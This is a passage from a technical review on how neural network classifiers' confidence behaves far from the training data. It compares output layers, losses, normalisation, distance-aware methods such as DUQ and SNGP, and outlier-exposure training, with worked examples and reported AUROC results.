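The drawback of this guarantee is that it depends on distance, not on whether an input is familiar. If γ is large, a new photograph of a known class may also be far from every training example in pixel space, and the classifier will be just as unsure about it as about an unfamiliar input. In 2019, Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

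A ReLU network's features still carry information about distance. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about natural posterior networks, which fit a probability density to the features of a ReLU network. The proof uses the same last region, where the features move away in a straight line as α grows. This linear growth drives the softmax towards certainty, but it also drives the density assigned to the features towards zero, provided that the rows of the matrix producing the features are linearly independent and the density has bounded derivatives.

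### When inputs really can grow

The theorem applies most directly to measurements with no natural upper limit. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares uncertainty estimates in binary classification and reports that every fully connected ReLU model gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution data. Adding training examples did not change this. Nonparametric Bayesian models, including a Gaussian process classifier, gave probabilities around 0.5 on the same data. The paper suggests that the piecewise linear form of ReLU networks may fully explain the extreme probabilities.

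Often only one input grows, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. The proof absorbs the fixed inputs into the constants of the first layer, which leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow. The corollary keeps the original condition on the rows of V, but that condition is not sufficient, because a network whose output does not depend on time could have distinct rows, and its confidence would stay the same as time increased. The rows have to differ in the columns for the inputs that grow.

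Hoffmann and Klein tested the prediction on simulated patients with ten levels of disease severity. Their network, which also received each patient's earlier records, was 78% accurate inside a training window of about 14 months and 14% accurate in the years on either side. Outside the window, its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence) was 0.64. These figures imply that the network was seriously overconfident there, but that its average confidence was at most about 0.78. That is some way below the theorem's limit, which Hoffmann and Klein say is already reached a few years beyond the data.

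A ReLU network trained on real brain scans from 2005 to 2008 had a calibration error of 0.10 on scans from those years and 0.52 on 92 scans from 2016 to 2022. The patients were at least eight years older in the later scans, so inputs other than time had also changed.

### Images with bounded pixels

An image can't be scaled up nearly as far. Scaling it along its ray brightens it, and an image whose brightest pixel is at 0.5 can only double before it leaves the permitted range. Most unfamiliar images differ from the training data in content rather than overall brightness, so the theorem has little bearing on them.

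Some evidence suggests that confidence can instead fall with distance. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied eight datasets and found that predictions tended to move towards the training set's class frequencies as inputs became less like the training data. For a balanced ten-class problem, that means a probability of about 0.1 for each class. In the networks they examined, the later layers responded more weakly to unfamiliar inputs, so the output depended largely on the networks' constants. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, were an exception.

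The two results are compatible because the theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs with norm at most 1, while the theorem concerns a single input scaled up without limit. In a ReLU network with no bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every logit by α. An unfamiliar image can therefore get small logits and a low-confidence prediction at its original brightness, but a high-confidence prediction once α is large enough.

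### Smooth activations

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smooth units such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. These networks have no exact linear regions, so the proof fails at its first step. But a GELU unit behaves almost identically to a ReLU unit when z is far from zero, which suggests that the conclusion still holds.

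A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but a network can grow on both sides when its units have input weights of both signs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to fit x² between -3 and 3. In one network, 34 units with positive input weights produced growth on the right, and 30 with negative ones produced growth on the left. Its outputs at x = 200 and x = -200 were about 1,100 and 1,180, consistent with linear growth in both directions. Of 15 networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every input weight ended up positive, so the output approached a constant on the left. This is a smooth version of the silent layer that violates the condition on rows.

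These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but if their outputs were the difference between two logits, linear growth would push the confidence toward 1, as it does for ReLU networks.

Sigmoid units level off in both directions, which keeps the output bounded. The output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a logit difference of 20 between two classes corresponds to a confidence of about 0.999999998.

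### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, computing both afresh for each input. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the result unchanged, and a network that uses it is no longer piecewise affine. Batch normalisation, by contrast, processes new inputs using averages stored during training, so it is a fixed affine step. The theorem therefore still covers standard residual networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation.

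Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analyse infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent with squared error. They prove that, for ReLU-type networks without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without bound for some training set. Adding at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and input. They also fitted networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the training data, the outputs of the plain networks continued in straight lines, while those of the normalised networks levelled off.

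The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues also show that for some networks with layer normalisation, no single bound covers all the weight settings that minimise the training loss. It isn't clear that the result carries over to cross-entropy, because the weights may never stop growing under that loss.

In transformers, whether normalisation bounds the output depends on where it is applied. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that the usual design normalises the input to each block but adds the block's output to a running total, which can carry unnormalised values through the network. Normalisation inside the blocks is therefore not enough to bound the output, but a final normalisation just before the output layer is, because it limits the length of the feature vector. In their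 regression experiments, predictions levelled off at fixed values as inputs moved beyond the training range. A transformer trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but its errors still grew sharply when the data shifted.

There is some evidence that layer normalisation also restrains confidence on ordinary text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that versions of the language model GPT-2 with these layers removed were significantly more overconfident than the originals. In the modified versions, certain neurons that normally regulate confidence had lost much of their effect. The comparison did not vary distance from the training data.

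In a transformer classifier with a final normalisation, confidence can't tend to 1 along a ray, but its upper limit may be very high. With 768 features and no learned rescaling, the feature vector has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 27.7. In a two-class problem, that allows a confidence within about a trillionth of 1.

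## How does confidence far away depend on the loss and output layer?

With training points at -1 and +1, a radial basis classifier returned to probabilities near 0.5 far from the data, while a ReLU network trained with the same loss can become ever more confident. With other output layers, confidence has other limits. To compare them, we use the two Gaussian classes on the line, with the input t as the network's only feature. Each class has a prototype, a point in feature space that represents it, and the prototypes are at the class centres, -1 and +1. We write d_k for the distance from the input to the prototype of class k.

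In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of what to predict outside the training domain, such as at t = 50, as a game in which an adversary picks the true labels there. They prove that predicting 1/K for every class minimises the worst-case loss, under a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They also call this prediction conservative, since a classifier trained on trucks could reasonably favour "truck" for an unfamiliar pickup.

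The table gives the probability of the right-hand class under each output layer. The last row instead gives the distance to the nearer of the two training examples, which are at -1 and +1.

| Output layer | Formula | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, linear logits | t and -t | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Softmax, squared distances | -d_k²/2 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 1 |
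| Softmax, unsquared distances | -d_k | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Softmax, cosines | cosine of feature and prototype | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Softmax, radial basis logits | exp(-d_k²) | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Inverse distances | 1/d_k² over its sum for all classes | 1 | 0.692 | 0.520 | 0.5 |
| Separate sigmoids, linear scores | 1/(1 + exp(-2t)) | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1.000 | 1 |
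| Separate sigmoids, distance scores | 2/(1 + exp(d_k)) | 1 | 0.036 | 10⁻²¹ | 0 |
| Separate radial basis kernels | exp(-d_k²/2) | 1 | 0.0003 | 10⁻⁵²¹ | 0 |
| Softmax with a quadratic extra class | t, -t and 0.1t² - 3 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0 |
| Nearest training example | squared distance | 0 | 16 | 2,401 | infinity |

Training would move the prototypes and change the scales, so the table shows the shape of each layer's response and not the outcome of a training run.

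### Squared distances

Prototype loss trains the features and the prototypes together. In the version Genç and colleagues tested, the logits are -τd_k², where d_k is the distance from an example's features to the prototype of class k and τ sets how sharp the probabilities are. Cross-entropy on these logits rewards features that lie closer to their own prototype than to the others. An added term penalizes the average squared distance between each example's features and their own prototype, which favors tight clusters.

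One might expect such a classifier to have low confidence on an input far from every prototype. Expanding the square for a feature vector f and a prototype m_k shows why it doesn't:

-τ‖f - m_k‖² = -τ‖f‖² + 2τ m_k·f - τ‖m_k‖².

The term -τ‖f‖² is the only one that reflects distance from all the classes at once, but it is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in the features. With τ = 1/2, the logit difference on the line is 2t, exactly as for the linear classifier. Genç and colleagues used τ = 0.1, which would lower the confidence at t = 5 to 0.881 but still give 0.999999998 at t = 50. The clustering term doesn't help, because it affects where the training features end up and not how the classifier computes probabilities from them.

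### Unsquared distances

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) uses unsquared distances in a loss called IsoMax. To the right of +1, each step adds the same amount to both distances, so their difference stays at 2 and the confidence at 0.881. In any number of dimensions, the difference between a point's distances to two prototypes can't exceed the distance between those prototypes, so confidence can't tend to 1 while the prototypes are fixed. In most directions, it doesn't return to 1/K either. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) reports this behavior in a two-dimensional test with ten classes, where the decision boundaries separated unbounded regions of uniform confidence.

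The height of the plateau depends on training. With prototypes at -p and +p, the logit difference is 2t up to t = p and 2p beyond it. Since 2t is the true log-odds, cross-entropy on a large sample is lower when the prototypes lie outside all the examples. The classifier then matches the linear one wherever there are data, and its confidence levels off only further out, at a much higher value. Padhy and colleagues describe a similar tendency in networks. Under the softmax, an example only has to be closer to its own prototype than to the others, so the prototypes tend to become pivot points rather than class centres.

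Two details of IsoMax work against this drift. Macêdo and colleagues start all the prototypes at zero and penalise large ones. They also multiply the distances by 10 during training and drop the factor afterwards. On the line, cross-entropy training with this factor puts the prototypes at only about -0.09 and +0.09. After the factor is dropped, confidence is about 0.54 at every t above 0.09. This agrees with Macêdo and colleagues' results in real networks, where a factor of 10 left the average prediction almost as uncertain as possible.

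The low plateau applies to familiar inputs too. The classifier on the line is right about 84% of the time, but its confidence is 0.54, and it gives t = 1 and t = 50 the same confidence. The output layer alone would not separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so if IsoMax does separate them, the network must be giving them different kinds of features. A later variant, *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021), normalises the prototypes, which stops them from drifting outwards, but it also learns a scale for the distances, which can raise the plateau instead.

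### Cosines and normalised logits

A cosine output layer scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the class's weight vector, usually multiplied by a scale. The score doesn't depend on the feature vector's length, so confidence is constant along any ray from the origin of feature space. On the line, the cosine can only be +1 or -1. With a scale of 1, confidence is therefore 0.881 everywhere to the right of zero, including at t = 0.01, where the classes are almost equally likely. A scale of 10 would raise it to 0.999999998. The layer prevents confidence from rising with distance, but it also discards any information about distance in the feature vector's length.

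LogitNorm, which Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, looks similar but has a different limit. It divides the whole logit vector f by its length before computing cross-entropy:

loss = -log [exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σ exp(f_k/(τ‖f‖))],

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all the classes. The aim is to remove the reward for ever larger logits. Only the direction of f affects the loss, and τ controls how low the loss can go. With ten classes and τ = 1, it can't fall below about 0.80, even for a perfect classifier, so Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

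The normalisation applies only during training. At test time, Wei and colleagues compute confidence from the raw logits, as their measurements confirm. The CIFAR-10 network's logits had an average length of 1.48 on familiar images, and a ten-class logit vector of that length can't give a confidence above 0.35. Without rescaling, the network was severely underconfident, with a calibration error of 67% and an accuracy of about 95%. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant reduced the error to 0.4%.

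Far from the training data, confidence under LogitNorm therefore has the same limit as that of the underlying network. With logits of wt and -wt on the line, every positive w gives the same training loss. If w = 1, the confidence is that of the linear classifier. If w = 0.02, the confidence is 0.51 at t = 1, 0.55 at t = 5 and 0.88 at t = 50, so it rises more slowly but still tends to 1.

LogitNorm's benefit must come from something other than this limit. Wei and colleagues found that with LogitNorm, the average logit length was only 0.49 on house-number photographs, a third of its value on familiar images. With ordinary cross-entropy, the lengths were 10.91 and 12.80, respectively. A direct penalty on logit length shrank both but didn't separate them (1.74 and 1.90). The gap under LogitNorm is useful, but it is only an observed pattern. The loss doesn't depend on logit length, so it can't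 guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have short logits.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead subtracts the mean from the logits after training, then normalises them. In a ReLU network, confidence along a ray then converges to a value below 1, because the direction of the logits converges even as their length grows. That value can still be very close to 1 if τ is small.

### Returning to 1/K

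The radial basis logits in the table give a confidence of only 0.727 at t = 1 because each basis function has a coefficient of 1, which training can raise.

Harmonic loss also returns to 1/K, but more slowly. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, define the probability of class k as

p_k = d_k⁻ⁿ / Σ d_j⁻ⁿ,

and train on the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. An example that sits exactly on its own prototype gets a probability of 1, so the weights can minimise the loss without growing forever. In a test with one point per class, Baek and colleagues found that the weights levelled off under harmonic loss but kept growing under cross-entropy.

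Far from all the prototypes, the ratios between the distances approach 1, so every probability approaches 1/K for any exponent n. On the line, the log-odds are n log[(t + 1)/(t - 1)], or roughly 2n/t for large t, so a larger n keeps confidence high farther out. Baek and colleagues used n = 1 in their small experiments but suggest roughly the square root of the number of dimensions for larger models. With 768 dimensions, n would be about 28, and the confidence on the line would be 0.99999 at t = 5, 0.75 at t = 50, and 0.51 at about t = 1,400. With a large exponent, the classifier may never receive an input far enough away for the probabilities to get close to 1/K.

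Baek and colleagues describe harmonic loss as scale-invariant. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, clarify that the probabilities stay the same when the features and the prototypes are scaled together. Scaling the features alone does change the probabilities, so they can return to 1/K far from the data. This doesn't happen with an angular distance such as one minus the cosine, which on the line gives the right-hand class a probability of 1 at every positive t. Miller-Golub and colleagues found that cosine distances offered the best trade-off between accuracy and carbon emissions on image tasks, so the probabilities from the version they favour there don't return to 1/K.

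Harmonic loss can also enclose a class. Baek and colleagues surrounded a point at the origin with four points from other classes, and only the harmonic layer learned to classify all five. However, their linear layer had no bias terms, so its logits were all zero at the origin whatever the weights. A linear layer with bias terms could have enclosed the middle point too.

### Rejecting every class

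Softmax and harmonic probabilities must add up to 1, so some known class always gets at least 1/K. A one-vs-all classifier drops this constraint. It has a separate sigmoid for each class, which estimates the probability that the input belongs to that class and not to any other. The loss adds up the binary cross-entropies:

loss = -log p_y - Σ log(1 - p_k),

with the sum running over the incorrect classes. It rewards a high probability for the correct class and low ones for the rest, and all of them can be low at once.

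The scores inside the sigmoids determine whether the probabilities are low far from the training data. For two classes on a line with linear scores of 2t and -2t, the probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier never rejects both classes. With more classes and dimensions, there may be a direction in which every linear score falls, and the classifier rejects every class far out in that direction. But every score then rises in the opposite direction, and every class gets a probability near 1 far out. ReLU features are never negative, which may make that opposite direction unreachable, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

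Padhy and colleagues therefore also tested distance scores, with

p_k = 2/(1 + exp(d_k)).

(Their paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would give values of 1 or more.) The factor of 2 makes the probability 1 at the prototype, and far from every protototype all the probabilities tend to zero. That may be desirable at t = 50, but a low probability can reflect either distance from the prototypes or doubt about which class is correct. At t = 3, where about 2% of right-hand examples lie further out, the right-hand class gets only 0.24, although the correct probability given the two classes is 0.998. At t = 0, where the classes overlap most, each gets 0.54. Padhy and colleagues found a related problem with images, where familiar ones that the network misclassified overlapped heavily with unfamiliar ones. They also found it hard to train networks from scratch with these losses when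 there were as many classes as in ImageNet.

Another way to reject every known class is to add an extra one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give a standard classifier one more logit,

z = w·f² + b,

where f² contains the squares of the features and every weight in w is positive. The added term is part of the output layer and not a penalty in the loss. The ordinary logits grow at most linearly with the features, so this quadratic one eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class can then tend to a probability of 1 along a ray, whatever the network. For ReLU networks they prove, under a condition on the last linear region, that the extra class wins in almost every direction. Their condition rules out identical rows in the matrix that produces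 the features, which is stricter than necessary, since it is enough for a single feature to keep growing.

The theorem doesn't determine how far from the data the extra class becomes the most probable. If its logit is 0.1t² - 3, this happens at about t = 12.4, and at t = 5 the classifier is still 99.6% confident in the right-hand class. Rashid and colleagues fit w and b with the help of outlier images, so this distance doesn't depend on the labelled data alone.

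They tested the limit on random noise images multiplied by 10,000, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Standard networks accepted more than 99% of the scaled noise on all five training sets, while networks with the quadratic logit accepted none. Networks with an ordinary extra class, which used a linear logit, were unreliable. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 20% on average over five runs, with an error bar just as large, as would happen if one run had accepted all the noise and the others none. The test confirms the theorem for inputs far outside the valid pixel range.

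### Losses that do not set a probability

Triplet loss compares three examples at a time: an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class. With D as the squared distance between features, it is

loss = max(0, D(anchor, positive) - D(anchor, negative) + 1).

The triplet loss falls as the features place the negative further away than the positive, and it reaches zero once the difference in distance equals a margin, here 1. Since the loss involves no class probabilities, Genç and colleagues give each test input the label of the nearest training example and use the distance to that example as the OOD score. Unlike a softmax confidence, this score grows without limit as features move away from the data. However, it barely reflects overlap between classes. With many training examples on the line, the nearest one is very close to t = 0, so the score there is low even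 though both classes are equally likely.

Average precision loss depends only on the order of scores. For each class, it ranks the training examples by their score for that class. At each example that belongs to the class, it computes the precision, the share of examples ranked at or above it that belong to the class. The loss for the class is 1 minus the average of these precisions, and the total loss is the sum over classes. If a class has two examples and they rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the loss for that class is 1/6.

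Replacing the scores t and -t with t/(1 + |t|) and -t/(1 + |t|) preserves both rankings, so the loss stays the same, but the softmax confidence now tends to 0.881 instead of 1 as |t| grows. Adding 10 to the original right-hand score, t, at every input also preserves both rankings, but it moves the decision boundary from t = 0 to t = -5. The exact form of the loss therefore doesn't determine the confidence or the boundary.

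For this loss, Genç and colleagues used networks with a linear output layer, so the limit far from the data is the same as for cross-entropy. They applied a softmax only to read the scores. The networks still classified about as accurately as those trained with cross-entropy, which suggests that the scores of different classes remain roughly comparable in practice.

### Strange inputs with familiar features

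All the limits above concern distance in feature space, but a network can map a very strange input onto familiar features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two input numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. The label depends only on the sign of the first number, apart from some noise, so the most accurate classifier ignores the second. If the network's only feature is the first number, the input (1, 1000) has the same feature as (1, 0). With a prototype at 1, a distance-based sigmoid or a radial basis kernel gives both inputs a probability of 1. No output layer can correct this, because the feature contains no information about the second number.

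Van Amersfoort and colleagues call the general problem feature collapse. It follows naturally from training for accuracy, since merging inputs that need the same label makes the classifier's task easier. Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), combines an output layer that can reject every class with a penalty meant to prevent collapse. The output layer computes a radial basis kernel for each class,

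K_c = exp(-‖W_c f - e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the class's centre, n is its number of dimensions and σ sets how quickly the kernel fades. Training applies a binary cross-entropy to each kernel, as in a one-vs-all classifier, and updates each centre as a running average of its class's transformed features.

The penalty is

λ(‖∇ΣK_c‖² - 1)²,

where the gradient is with respect to the input. It discourages the sum of the kernels from changing too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. A penalty only on rapid change would not be enough, because a function that ignores its input satisfies it perfectly. On a synthetic set of two interlocking crescents, DUQ was confident only near the data with the two-sided penalty, but had patches of confidence far away with the one-sided penalty or none.

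Even the two-sided penalty doesn't rule out collapse. It sets the overall steepness at an input but not the direction, so a network can satisfy it even if its output depends only on the first number in the example and not the second. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty did help in their hardest test, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary softmax network. For clothing against digits, the penalty strength they used for CIFAR-10 lowered the AUROC. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation, a different constraint, replaced the gradient penalty.

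Spectral normalisation limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It is also the basis of SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), the method of Liu, Padhy and colleagues, which aims to keep distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs. The condition is

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) - h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where h maps inputs to features and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound is the one that prevents collapse.

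A residual network can satisfy this condition because each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose that g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1. The correction can then change the distance between two inputs by at most αd, where d is their original distance, so they end up between (1 - α)d and (1 + α)d apart. Distinct inputs therefore never collapse to the same point, but over ten blocks with α = 0.5, the distance between them can shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of about 58.

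The output layer of SNGP is a Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance as well as a mean. The variance increases as features move away from the training features. The classifier uses it to shrink the logits, which pulls the probabilities towards 1/K for K classes. To save computation, SNGP approximates the process with a finite set of cosine functions. Cosines don't fade with distance, so the return to 1/K is only approximate. At some very large distances, the functions return close to their values at a training point.

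In a version of the crescents test, Liu, Padhy and colleagues got low confidence away from the crescents only when they combined spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer. With spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, the network stayed confident far from the data. With a Gaussian process on unconstrained features, it was still confident on some unfamiliar points because it had mapped them to the same features as familiar ones.

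In real image networks, the guarantee is weaker. The theorem requires as many features as inputs, whereas classifiers usually compress an image into far fewer numbers. Liu, Padhy and colleagues say that strictly preserving distance is impossible in that case and probably undesirable, because it would restrict what the network can learn. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), also reports that convolutional layers performed best with a looser bound than the theorem assumes, and leaves open whether some other mechanism explains the results.

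*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty that comes from very different networks fitting the same data.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), a later method, keeps the ordinary softmax and fits a Gaussian density to each class's features after training. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, describes the softmax entropy as a measure of overlap between classes and the density as a measure of unfamiliarity, so the two kinds of uncertainty are not combined into one number. DDU still relies on spectral normalisation and residual connections to keep the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of familiar ones. Valdenegro-Toro considers the need to change the model a drawback of both DUQ and DDU, but both can estimate uncertainty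 with only one network.

Preserving distance also requires choosing which distance to preserve. Liu, Padhy and colleagues define distance by meaningful differences, such as the difference in meaning between two sentences. But spectral normalisation controls the ordinary distance between lists of numbers, and two photographs of the same cat can be further apart in pixels than a cat and a dog. The example with the input (1, 1000) poses the same difficulty, because the labelled data are the same whether the second number is a medical measurement or the temperature on a distant planet. The classifier should flag a value of 1,000 in the first case, but van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that it is right to ignore it in the second.

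## What changes when outliers are part of the objective?

With labelled data alone, a classifier's behaviour far away depends on its architecture and its starting weights, because the loss measures nothing there. An outlier term changes this. During training the classifier also receives inputs from outside its classes, and the objective becomes

average of -log p_y over the labelled examples + λ × average of -(1/K) Σ log p_k over the outliers,

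where y is the correct class, the sum runs over all K classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second part is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write it as a divergence from the uniform distribution, which differs only by a constant. Other outlier terms work on cosines instead of probabilities.

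### A uniform target or a reject class

Suppose the classifier can represent any function. At an input x, let p_in be the density of the labelled data, p_out the density of the outliers and P(k | x) the correct probability of class k among the labelled data. The objective is then lowest when

p_k = [p_in P(k | x) + λ p_out/K] / [p_in + λ p_out].

When outliers are part of the objective, the optimal prediction is a weighted average of the correct class probabilities and uniform ones. Density cancels out of an ordinary class posterior, but here it affects confidence through the ratio of the training density p_in to the outlier density p_out. Confidence therefore depends on the choice of outliers as much as on the training data.

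The alternative is to add a class K + 1 for outliers, usually called a reject class, and train with ordinary cross-entropy. The table compares the ideal classifier under each approach for the two Gaussian classes on the line, with λ = 1 and outliers spread evenly between -10 and 10.

| t | Right-hand class, no outliers | Right-hand class, uniform target | Right-hand class, reject class added | Reject class |
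|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.722 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.675 | 0.350 | 0.649 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

With the uniform target, confidence is about 0.5 both at t = 0, where the classes overlap, and at t = 5, where there are almost no data. The reject class distinguishes these cases. It also closes the boundary around the data, because the classifier now predicts the right-hand class only between t = 0 and about t = 2.66. With the uniform target, the only decision boundary is still t = 0, so an outer edge requires a threshold on confidence.

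Neither method helps beyond t = 10, where there are no training outliers. The ideal classifier would become nearly certain again there, and a real network's output would depend on its outermost linear region.

### Generating outliers near the edge

Outliers can cover a whole input space if it is a line, but not if it is an image space with thousands of dimensions, so Lee and colleagues suggested covering only the edge of the data. They trained a small network on two Gaussian classes in the plane, using 100 outliers each time. The network stayed overconfident close to the labelled data when the outliers were scattered over a square of side 100. When they were scattered over a square of side 40, about six times as densely, the network was confident only on the labelled data, even across the larger square. Lee and colleagues inferred that the effect of outliers near the edge might spread outwards.

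To find such outliers for images, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator is normally trained only to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Lee and colleagues also trained it to produce images for which the classifier's prediction is close to uniform, which should move the generated images toward the edge of the data. They trained the classifier at the same time, using the generated images as outliers.

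In their experiments, detection depended heavily on the source of the outliers. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on every unfamiliar dataset tested. Using house numbers as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier was less effective. Its AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.999 on other house numbers but fell from 0.407 to 0.348 on scene photographs from the LSUN collection. Generated outliers, which required no outside data, raised the AUROC on those scenes to 0.751.

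Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's reward. Their generator produces images that are unlike the training data but that the classifier labels confidently, and the classifier is then trained to assign them low confidence. These images need not lie near the edge of the training data. On three unfamiliar image datasets, the AUROC was about 12% higher on average than with the method of Lee and colleagues.

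### Why doubt need not spread outwards

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the assumption that a classifier trained to have low confidence at the edge of the data will also have low confidence further out. They placed two Gaussian classes at (-10, 0) and (10, 0) and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 500 units, as Lee and colleagues had. When they used outliers only near the edge and trained the network to predict a uniform distribution on them, it was highly confident at many points further out. When they assigned the same outliers to a reject class instead, it correctly rejected the distant test points. Both methods worked when the training outliers covered the whole test square.

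A small network on the line shows why. Put the training examples at -1 and +1 and the outliers at -3 and +3, and let the right-hand logit exceed the left-hand one by

g(x) = 2relu(x) - 3relu(x - 1)

for positive x, with the mirror image on the other side. The difference is 2 at the training example and exactly 0 at the outlier, so the outlier term is as low as it can be. But the line keeps falling. At x = 13 the difference is -10, and the network gives the left-hand class a probability of 0.99995. The outlier fixes the value of g at one point and leaves its slope free. For confidence to stay at 0.5, the slope would have to become exactly zero beyond x = 3, and nothing in the objective asks for that.

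The requirement on a reject class is easier to meet, because its logit only has to grow faster than the others. Suppose the known classes have logits x and -x, and the reject class has logit 3|x| - 4, which takes two ReLU units. The class with logit x wins at x = 1, but the reject class overtakes it at x = 2 and leads by 22 at x = 13. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still holds, but now the reject class's probability tends to 1. In many dimensions, the reject class has to win in every outer region, and Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. If part of the edge of the data has no outliers, a known class may still win in that direction.

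That makes the generator's coverage important, and Vernekar and colleagues found it incomplete. Lee and colleagues had shown their generator tracing the edge of a two-dimensional dataset, but the classifier guiding it had already trained on outliers from around the data. When Vernekar and colleagues tried the method without this earlier training on outliers, and after much tuning, the generator produced points close to the data but missed parts of the edge. Full coverage is presumably harder for images.

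*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The images it can reconstruct form a curved surface in pixel space. The method makes some outliers by moving training images off this surface at right angles, and others by decoding codes at the fringe of the training codes. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with codes of 8 numbers there are 776 perpendicular directions at each image, which gives an idea of how hard it is to cover the edge of the data properly.

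Combined with a reject class, these outliers worked well on simple images, though all the training images were greyscale. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, had an AUROC of 0.987 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.670 for the method of Lee and colleagues. In the hardest MNIST test, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 had an AUROC of 0.938 on the digits 5 to 9, slightly below the 0.942 obtained from the confidence of an ordinary softmax network. In the corresponding test on clothing, the AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.925.

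### Real photographs as outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took outliers from large existing datasets. For the small-image classifiers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs with a uniform target on the outliers and λ = 0.5.

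| Training set | AUROC before | AUROC after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
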